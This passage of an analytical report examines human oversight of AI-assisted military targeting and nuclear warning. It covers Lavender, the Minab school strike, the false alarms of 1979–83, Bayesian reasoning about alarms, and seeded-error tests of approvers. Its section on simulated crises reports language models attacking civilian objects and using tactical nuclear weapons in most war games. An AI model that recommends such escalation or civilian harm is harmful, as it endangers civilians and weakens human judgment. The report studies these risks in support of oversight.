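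Later reporting doesn't fully support either side. In December 2024 *The Washington Post* described a rule that two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to back a Lavender prediction; the military later reduced this to one. This procedure was stricter than a glance to check that the target was male, which suggests that practice differed between units or changed over time. But the *Post* also reported a soldier's claim that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without corroborating the prediction. The same month *The New York Times* reported an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The order supports part of Abraham's account of civilian deaths, but it is not evidence of the quality of Lavender's lists.

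Claims about the Gospel are less detailed and mostly concern its speed. Airwars repeats an officer's comparison to a "mass assassination factory," originally made to *+972*. In 2023, the military said it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A complete match could mean that both are very accurate, but it would also result if the person copied the machine, and a force that measures only agreement cannot tell which has happened.

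A larger sample would not fix the problems with the 10% error figure. Taken at face value, the figure would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. That is not a count of people killed, because nobody outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked, or how many it attacked because Lavender had marked them. The public also doesn't know who judged the sample, what they counted as a link to Hamas, or whether the cut-off score changed afterwards. If the checkers used the same phone data as the model, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it was right.

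The systems existed, and the military used them to help produce targets. Several officers allege, in enough detail to take seriously, that reviews were very short and that the error rate was known. The military says its rules required more than this, but even if they did, approvers may not have followed them. Only the review logs could show how long approvers took and how often they refused, and the military has not released them.

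### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, even AI's role is uncertain. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, stepped out of his home in al-Qaim after hearing noise overhead. A missile hit a car beside him, and he died within seconds.

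That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars reports that she linked Project Maven to these strikes. The United States later accepted that it had unintentionally killed al-Rawi. The Defense Department sent his brother a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025, but the letter did not explain what had happened. The family says it received no compensation from the US military.

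Airwars and The Independent connected the two facts in March 2026 and asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore described.

Airwars treats the replies as contradictory. Both could be true if the investigators never asked about AI, but then finding no indication of it would be little evidence that it wasn't used. That possibility fits the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments Airwars has read, none of which examined the technology used to choose the target. Either way, the command can't say what information, if any, a machine provided, and it has not published what the approver knew or how long the review took.

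Some of the basic facts are also unsettled. Airwars' earlier record of the incident cites an official report from December 2024 that admitted two civilian deaths without specifying whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. A later Pentagon review admitted one. Most sources said that al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, but one listed him among a local brigade's "martyrs". The US military's acceptance that he was a civilian is stronger evidence than that listing, since it had no obvious reason to concede the point.

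The evidence is therefore not strong enough to call him the first civilian known to have died in an AI-assisted strike, and the investigation's own headline is phrased as a question. Even if a vision model found the target, that might not explain his death. The model could have been right about the car, or whatever else the missile was meant to hit, and he could have died because nobody saw him walk into the street. Airwars mentions that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain, but that general figure doesn't establish what happened in one street in al-Qaim.

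The missing record is itself a failure, and an easy one to prevent. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If such a label stayed with the target through to the strike file, investigators could at least answer the first question a victim's family would ask, which is whether AI was involved.

### The school in Minab

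On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab at about 11.20 am. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and staff had begun calling parents to collect their children no more than half an hour before the strike.

Counts of the dead differ slightly. In April the local prosecutor reduced Iran's official figure from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars (2026), in a record last updated on 8 October, lists between 157 and 168 dead and identified at least 157 by name. Its count includes 123 to 125 children, and the 123 in the minimum count were all 13 or younger.

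The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The fullest account of it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials described a buildup of small failures, most of them long before anyone approved a strike.

The building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database that supplies targets, which continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

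The old entry went into the Maven Smart System with the other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that work on proposed target lists, one stage of the process, took several minutes in Maven, compared with hours of staff time in earlier wars. Nobody has published how long any lawyer, analyst or commander spent on Minab, or what the person who approved the target saw.

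No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Review by these teams was never mandatory, but it had become routine. The officials could not say whether it would have caught the error. It seems likely to have helped, because the teams' job included mapping civilian surroundings and the school's playground was visible from space.

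NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report from June that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already visible in commercial pictures. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or perhaps it showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school. A newer picture would fix the first problem, but fixing the second would require an analyst with time to examine the image.

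### What can be said about AI at Minab

Maven contained the wrong entry, presented it to planners and was part of the process that put it on the first day's list. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces used advanced AI to sift large amounts of data in the war and said that people made the final decisions on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026). Neither this use of AI nor Claude's reported role in the first day's attacks establishes that a model chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack it.

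The database error predated the software, and a clerk using a paper list from the same database would have had the same wrong entry. No public evidence shows that a vision model mislabelled the building or that a language model wrote something false about it. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the published evidence does not contradict it.

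Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff believed it would. If the account is correct, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence had been checked, when the system may never have been built to flag such problems.

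Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. This is probably an improvement, but it also makes the staff's old assumption partly true, which could encourage them to check even less. The function can only compare records it can access, and the 2019 note was in an unconnected system.

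The speed of AI and misplaced reliance on it may have contributed to the mistake, but the outdated record, the disconnected note, the staff cuts and the rush each had human causes. A headline that attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain" makes the software sound like the source of a mistake it passed along.

Planners had a serious reason to strike many places at once, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. This explains the deadline for the list as a whole, but it is a weak reason for including a fixed site that nobody had looked at properly and that could have waited. A list of 1,000 targets that was 99.9% correct would still have contained one such mistake.

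### What investigators have concluded about Minab

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible and had pointed to outdated targeting data. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a broadcast of an NPR interview, confirms the finding of responsibility. The government has conceded less in public. Cooper, the commander, told Congress in May that the strike "correlated" with a US one, and described the school as being on "an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] base". Almost three months had passed by then, and his description was still close to the classification that had put the school on the list.

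Associated Press (2026) quotes a US official as saying that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold the full report until after the elections at the earliest. The report appears not to have been released by early December. The House and Senate defence bills both contain language meant to force its release.

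A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from the strikes on the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) had judged in March that the weapons were accurate and guided.

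Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. Someone aimed at that building, but the wording does not mean they knew it was a school. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes a passage from the UN report that accuses the United States of recklessness, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, mostly by attacking the Human Rights Council that commissioned it.

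According to Reuters, the UN mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry does not include this claim, but both accounts could be true. If a tip about the commander drove the decision, the approver had to judge whether he was there that morning as well as whether an old database entry was reliable, and a fresh look at the building would have been even more important.

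| Claim about Minab | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|
| US Tomahawks hit the school | Missile remnants and a preliminary US finding; no formal public admission |
| More than 150 people died, most of them children | Names compiled by Airwars; official Iranian toll of 156 |
| The target data were years out of date | US officials and satellite pictures; full report unreleased |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials close to the inquiry |
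| AI chose or misidentified the school | No public evidence |
| Intelligence placed a commander at the site | UN mission, as reported by Reuters |
| The strike was a war crime | UN mission, on reasonable grounds; US government rejects it; no court has ruled |

### Which condition failed

The conditions for a working veto were time, independent information, skill, authority and freedom from penalty. There is almost no published evidence on the last, because investigators rarely ask whether an officer was afraid to refuse. Only the other four can be compared, with a different degree of confidence in each case.

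| Case | Condition that failed | What the machine got right or wrong | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Skill in reading the data under stress; time was also short | Data right, but altitude trend hard to see | Official inquiry with recorded data |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Independent information; about a minute to decide | Took a jet for an anti-radiation missile | British board of inquiry |
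| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Authority in practice: the system may have fired without an order to fire | Took a jet for a ballistic missile | US investigation; auto-fire detail from Scharre |
| Lavender, Gaza | Time and independent information, if the officers are right | Reportedly wrong about 10% of the people it marked | Unnamed officers; the military disputes them |
| The Gospel, Gaza | Unknown | Unknown | No published review records |
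| Al-Rawi, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown, including whether AI played a part | Pentagon replies to Airwars and The Independent |
| Minab, 2026 | Independent information: the 2019 note never reached the target database; haste probably made it worse | Carried a wrong entry that people had left in place | Officials describing an unreleased inquiry; satellite pictures |

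## Human judgment in warning and escalation decisions

A mistaken response to a missile warning could start a war and kill far more people than a mistaken strike on a truck. Escalation decisions range from steps a commander can reverse, such as raising an alert level or dispersing aircraft, to irreversible ones, such as striking first or retaliating for a reported attack.

Real attacks are also extremely rare. An imagery analyst sees many genuine launchers, but no officer watching for nuclear missiles has ever seen a nuclear attack on the screen. Even smaller decisions produce little feedback. If a commander disperses aircraft and no attack comes, usually nobody can find out whether the move deterred one or was pointless. The adversary also reacts to any move the commander makes, including one made in response to a false warning.

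### The US alarms of 1979 and 1980

In 1979, the US warning system's satellites detected the heat of missile engines and its radars tracked the missiles. Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, processed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a reserve command post and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts conferred. The Senate inquiry *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described three levels of conference.

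| Conference | Who took part | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 3,703 routine, plus 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | None, then or earlier |

Duty officers therefore considered a possible threat to North America almost twice a week. One of the four threat assessments, in March 1980, concerned real missiles. Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but people still had to work out what it meant, as with the forty launchers leaving their garrison.

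On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money.

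Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo preserved in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, so their officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in response to the alarm, but the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

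Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, gave a more dramatic account of that day that is probably partly wrong. He wrote that a colonel woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. But the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time. Another alarm came before dawn in June 1980, so the story may combine the two events.

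That alarm began at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's screen showed submarine missiles. Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had changed some zeros to twos.

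Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. But the alert procedures didn't stop at once. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the incident, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as was standard for such a conference. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

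Some of the fixes were simple, and each gave people a better chance of spotting a false message before they acted on it. NORAD's staff got a display of what their own system was sending to the other posts, which they could not see before June 1980. The line check no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, in most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed first.

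After the November alarm, Brown had assured Carter that such an incident could not recur. He was right only in the narrow sense that the June alarm had a different cause. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged both failures preventable, but a later GAO review found that false events had continued.

The Soviet leadership was alarmed too. In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979), Brezhnev called the November signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". Carter's officials replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

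### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported one US missile launch and then four more. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) says the system rated the first warning as highly reliable. The most likely cause of the false alarm is that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

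Petrov judged the warning false. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only that year. Physics Today reports that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But radar could detect missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so at first the lack of a radar detection was no evidence either way. Forden and colleagues write that Petrov then took no action, while Korducki writes that he telephoned his commanders and reported a false alarm.

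The radars gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30. But there was no radar data to check the satellites against during the extra minutes, so a leader who insisted on confirmation still had at most 15. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle. This was an improvement because sunlight could not cause a false alarm on both satellites at once, and the second could report before the radars.

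### What the false alarms cannot prove

Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers who studied the cause of the false alarm, doubts that Petrov, famous as the man who saved the world, prevented a war. Podvig told Korducki that the alert passed automatically to several higher levels of command, and that Soviet leaders would not have launched without direct evidence of nuclear explosions on their soil. Chatham House suggests that the leadership might have issued a preliminary command to ready the system for a launch order, a smaller but still serious danger.

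A larger difficulty is that all these alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning unread would have had a perfect record. The cases are good evidence that people can reject a false alarm, but almost no evidence of whether the same people would have recognised a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem when they asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

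Brown concluded that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, was less confident. He thought officers might have reacted more strongly if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false data or if relations had been worse. Sagan's view seems safer, because the people involved were also lucky that the June 1980 data were plainly nonsense. If a language model misread intercepted radio traffic, it could give every command post the same clear, consistent warning, and officers would lose two of their reasons for doubt.

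Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because of an inference about American strategy rather than evidence about missiles. The inference was sensible, but a small first strike aimed at the Soviet leadership might have looked much like what he saw.

### The chance that a warning is real

Bayes' rule, which gave the chance that a flagged truck was a launcher, also works for warnings. With yearly rates, it becomes:

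> chance that an alarm is real = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + f)

Here *a* is the chance of an attack in a year, *d* is the share of attacks the system detects, and *f* is the number of false alarms a year. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it produces two false alarms a year. The US record of four threat assessments in 18 months is close to that rate. Over 1,000 years, the system would produce about one real alarm and 2,000 false ones, so any given alarm has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real.

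A second sensor helps greatly if its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose it also detects 99% of attacks but repeats only 1% of the first sensor's false alarms. Both sensors then give a false alarm together only 0.02 times a year, and the chance that a double alarm is real rises to about 5%. If a crisis raises the yearly chance of an attack to 1 in 20, the chance that a double alarm is real rises to about 71%.

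| What the sensors report | Ordinary year (attack chance 1 in 1,000) | Crisis (attack chance 1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor raises an alarm, no second sensor | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| Both raise an alarm, and the second repeats 1% of false alarms | 5% | 71% |
| Both raise an alarm, but the second repeats 20% of false alarms | 0.2% | 11% |
| First raises an alarm, but the second is working and shows nothing | 0.0005% | 0.025% |

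The bottom row is closest to the position of the US officers in November 1979 and June 1980, whose working sensors showed no attack. This helps explain how they reached a sound conclusion within a few minutes.

The chance of attack needed to justify acting depends on the action a leader is considering. A 5% chance of nuclear attack is ample reason to wake senior officers and start bomber engines, since crews can switch the engines off again, but it is nowhere near enough to justify a launch. Even at 71%, a leader who retaliated would run a 29% risk of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

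The least certain number in the calculation is the chance of an attack. The United States has faced intercontinental missiles for more than 60 years without being hit by one. That record is compatible with a constant yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and with one of 1 in 25. Staff can calculate how an alarm should change their estimate, but the estimate they start from is a political judgment.

### When the crisis estimate reuses the warning data

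The sensors perform identically in both columns of the table. The rise from 5% to 71% comes entirely from someone's estimate that a crisis has made an attack 50 times more likely, so the source of that estimate matters a great deal.

Suppose a language model reads early satellite reports and intercepted radio traffic, then drafts an assessment that raises the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 20. An hour later, the staff combine that figure with an alarm based on the same satellite reports, counting the same evidence twice. If nothing else pointed to an attack, they should still have started from 1 in 1,000 and reached 5%, but the commander sees 71%. The error is easy to miss because the "political assessment" and "sensor warning" probably appear as separate items, perhaps from separate offices.

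The adversary's reactions can cause a similar error. A commander disperses aircraft because of the assessment, and the other side sees them move and raises its own alert. The software then reports this new data as further evidence of hostile intent, even though the commander's own decision caused the higher alert.

A crisis can also change the other inputs. Both sides move more forces and hold more exercises, so false alarms may become more common. If false double alarms rise from 0.02 to 0.1 a year, the 71% falls to 33%. If the 1 in 20 chance of attack is concentrated in a two-week crisis instead of spread over a year, the figure rises from 71% to about 98%, because the sensors have only two weeks in which to produce false alarms. These results vary too widely for any leader to treat them as measurements, but they are useful for showing which assumption matters most.

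The staff should therefore write down the crisis estimate, with its date and sources, before an alarm arrives. People who have not seen the alarm should review the estimate. The staff should also show the commander the result for an ordinary year. If the commander would act differently at 5% than at 71%, the commander knows that the decision depends on the crisis estimate and can ask what it was based on.

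### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first joint statement by the United States and China on the subject. It was a single sentence with no definitions or means of verification, and Biden left office two months later.

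The sentence is narrower than an earlier American commitment. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions about nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States jointly made a similar promise that year. The word "informing" matters because it could cover the people who assess a warning. The first version of the US Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, contained similar language, but the version that other states later endorsed did not.

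The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. This statement of policy does not create a specific prohibition.

The Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would categorically forbid the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The bill does not forbid the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had proposed in a separate bill in June 2026.

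The clause is still pending with the rest of the defence bill, and the administration might dispute or ignore it even if it passes. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department* reports that the administration has responded to some provisions of the previous year's act by denying that Congress may limit its power, or by refusing to comply. If that happened again, Congress would have to rely on its control of spending, on oversight or on impeachment.

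The ban would rule out the most dangerous arrangement, but it would not have prevented any of the false alarms. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, machines supplied false information, but people still made the decisions. A president with six minutes and one AI-written assessment would also still make the decision, so that arrangement would satisfy both the Lima sentence and the Senate clause.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, is an extreme example of how little human control can mean. If the leadership was out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missile force. These officers were the humans in the loop, but they had almost no independent information to judge the situation by.

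Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping responsibility for deciding whether the country was under attack separate from responsibility for responding, a safeguard the newer promises lack. They thought the two tasks required different judgments at a time of great pressure. Software that drafts both the warning and a list of responses could remove that separation without anyone deciding to do so.

### Language models in simulated crises

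The US military is already developing planning software that uses language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The software is meant to draft operational plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated war games, starting with the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

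Drinkall tested three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models acted for rival states over several turns and chose from a fixed list of actions. All three attacked civilian objects, with Llama averaging 3.47 attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, and the average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Choosing a supplier can therefore affect how much civilian harm the model's advice allows, though a buyer might see the choice as purely technical.

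In a different 2025 test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios as separate questions instead of an unfolding crisis. The models differed considerably in how readily they recommended escalation. They also often recommended less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. If a military system kept that bias, American and Chinese commanders could describe the same stand-off and receive different advice because of their country's name.

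In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models escalated in response to threats more often than they complied. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

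These results are a poor basis for predicting what would happen in a real crisis. Drinkall says the tests cannot predict how versions of the models adapted for military use would behave. Payne's results come from only 21 games, and suppliers have since released newer models than any of those tested. The rules of a game can also encourage escalation, for example by rewarding territory or by offering many more hostile actions than peaceful ones. A model may also treat a fictional war as a story that needs a climax.

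A high rate of escalation also means little without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The study used older models.

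The simulations by Drinkall and Payne also have the model act as the leader, whereas current policy has it advise the leader. For human oversight, it matters more whether a leader who reads a model's recommendation becomes more likely to escalate, and whether the leader notices when the recommendation is bad. A model that is slightly too ready to recommend raising the alert could be more dangerous, because each of its recommendations would look reasonable, than an aggressive model whose advice is obviously reckless.

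### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Supporters argue that these systems give leaders more time to think. Drinkall quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, as saying that AI can speed up commanders' decisions and improve their "quality and accuracy". An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which limits how long a leader has to decide. If the staff need ten minutes to assemble the evidence and software can do it in two, the leader gains eight minutes.

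In most crises, though, the deadline depends on what the other side might do. American military doctrine has long drawn on the ideas of John Boyd, an air force officer who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. If both sides buy software that lets them prepare an attack in two hours instead of twelve, each has to plan for an attack within two hours, so each has less time to deliberate than before, even with faster analysis.

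A force's own procedures can also use up the time that faster warning saves. Under the Strategic Air Command's rule of June 1980, faster software would only have led bomber crews to start their engines sooner. The president's staff, too, can be tempted to act sooner if an assessment arrives early with a list of responses attached, because waiting may start to look like indecision.

A quick check that can disprove an alarm gives leaders time. In November 1979, the direct feed from the sensors exposed the error within a minute. Producing military options faster does not help leaders establish whether an attack is real. Most of the public case for AI in command concerns planning and options, but in the documented false alarms, fast checking was what helped.

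No published experiment appears to have measured whether leaders deliberate longer when they have such tools. Payne's result with deadlines suggests that a time limit can change a model's advice as well as a person's judgment, so staff should at least check whether a recommendation changes when they remove the deadline from the request.

A commander can also decide beforehand how to use any time saved. The system could withhold response options until a second source has reported, or the rules could require a minimum wait before any irreversible step. The commander could also use some of the time to contact the adversary, whose answer does not depend on the commander's own sensors. Washington and Moscow signed a protocol on emergency nuclear messages in 1976, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A denial would be weak evidence,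 since an attacker would lie. But the theatre commander who expects an attack within twelve hours could use one of those hours to ask why forty launchers have left their garrison and check whether the answer fits what the launchers do next.

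## Testing whether human oversight works

A force can test whether its approvers catch mistakes by placing known ones, called *seeded errors*, in an exercise. Airports have tested screeners this way for more than twenty years. Software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, and supervisors count how many the screeners report. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, suggests a similar test for civilian decisions. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping exercises", which use deliberately misleading information, among the options an organisation should consider. No armed force appears to have published the results of such a test on its targeting staff.

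### How to run the test

The assessor begins by writing down which errors the review is supposed to catch. For the truck, these might include a drilling rig labelled as a launcher, two reports from one video presented as independent, an out-of-date list of protected sites, and a van that arrived after the legal review. Each error planted in the exercise needs a correct answer, decided beforehand, and a way for reviewers to discover the error. If only a low-angle pass could prove that the truck is a rig, the team must be able to order one and get a picture back.

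Some files raise questions with no agreed answer, such as whether the expected harm to a family would be excessive. Several experienced lawyers and commanders can judge these files separately before the test, and the assessor should exclude from the score any on which they disagree.

Tests that replay real cases are harder to dismiss as artificial. An assessor could rebuild the Minab file as it stood in February 2026, with the analyst's 2019 note in an unconnected system, and see whether any team asks for a new picture. The place names and layout would have to change because the teams would recognize the case from the news.

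For escalation decisions, the exercise must include real attacks as well as false alarms, so that nobody can pass by dismissing every warning. The assessor can also plant an error by basing the crisis estimate on the same satellite reports that set off the alarm, so that the same evidence is counted twice.

These tests should run on a separate system. Unlike a screener who misses a fake gun, an approver who accepts a fake nomination on a live system could endanger people by sending an aircraft to a real farm. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 began when attack-simulation software reached the live display.

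The exercise should otherwise resemble normal work, with the usual queue, deadlines and one-page summaries. Staff should know that tests happen but not how many errors to expect. The share of errors is hard to choose. If 10% of nominations are wrong in the exercise but only 2% in real operations, the exercise probably overstates how well the team catches errors, because people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. But at 2%, an assessor needs 3,000 nominations to include 60 errors, so a realistic test may have to run in small batches over months.

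Scoring needs a rule for decisions other than a plain refusal. A request for another drone pass should count as a catch if that pass would have exposed the error. Reviewers should also state their reasons, so that the assessor can tell a team that spotted the error from one that refused because the bomb was too big.

### Two teams with the same refusal rate

Suppose two teams each review the same 600 nominations, of which 60 contain seeded errors and 540 are sound.

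| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors refused, out of 60 | 45 (75%) | 7 (12%) |
| Sound nominations refused, out of 540 | 27 (5%) | 65 (12%) |
| Total refused, out of 600 | 72 (12%) | 72 (12%) |
| Errors among the 528 approved | 15 (3%) | 53 (10%) |

Both teams refuse 12% of the nominations they see, but only Team A can tell a bad nomination from a good one. Team B does no better than chance, since 72 refusals picked at random would include about 7 errors and 65 sound nominations. Of the targets Team B approves, 10% are wrong, the same share as among all the nominations it reviewed.

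Wilson's formula, used earlier for detectors, gives 95% intervals for the share of errors each team would catch in the long run. They are about 63% to 84% for Team A and 6% to 22% for Team B, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. Team A's interval is still wide, so its commander can say that the team catches most errors of this kind, but not that it reliably catches three in four.

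The average can also hide a weakness on one type of case. Team A might have caught all 15 cases of a clinic beside the aim point but only 6 of the 15 drilling rigs. With so few rigs in the test, its long-run catch rate for rigs could be from 20% to 64%. The intervals are also too narrow if one tired reviewer accounted for most of the misses.

The override rate, which is the share of nominations that reviewers refuse, mixes two quantities that an assessor needs to know separately:

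> override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here *e* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones the team refuses, and *f* is the share of sound ones it refuses. When 10% of nominations are wrong, a team that catches every error and refuses 2% of sound nominations has an override rate of about 12%, and so does a team that catches no errors and refuses 13% of sound nominations. In real operations nobody knows *e* either, so a falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that the staff have stopped checking.

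Raees and Papangelis's review excluded studies that measured only how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer, because neither rate shows whether people relied on the AI when they should have. A military force would make this problem worse by setting its approvers a target for overrides, since a team could meet the target by refusing at random.

### Finding the cause of each miss

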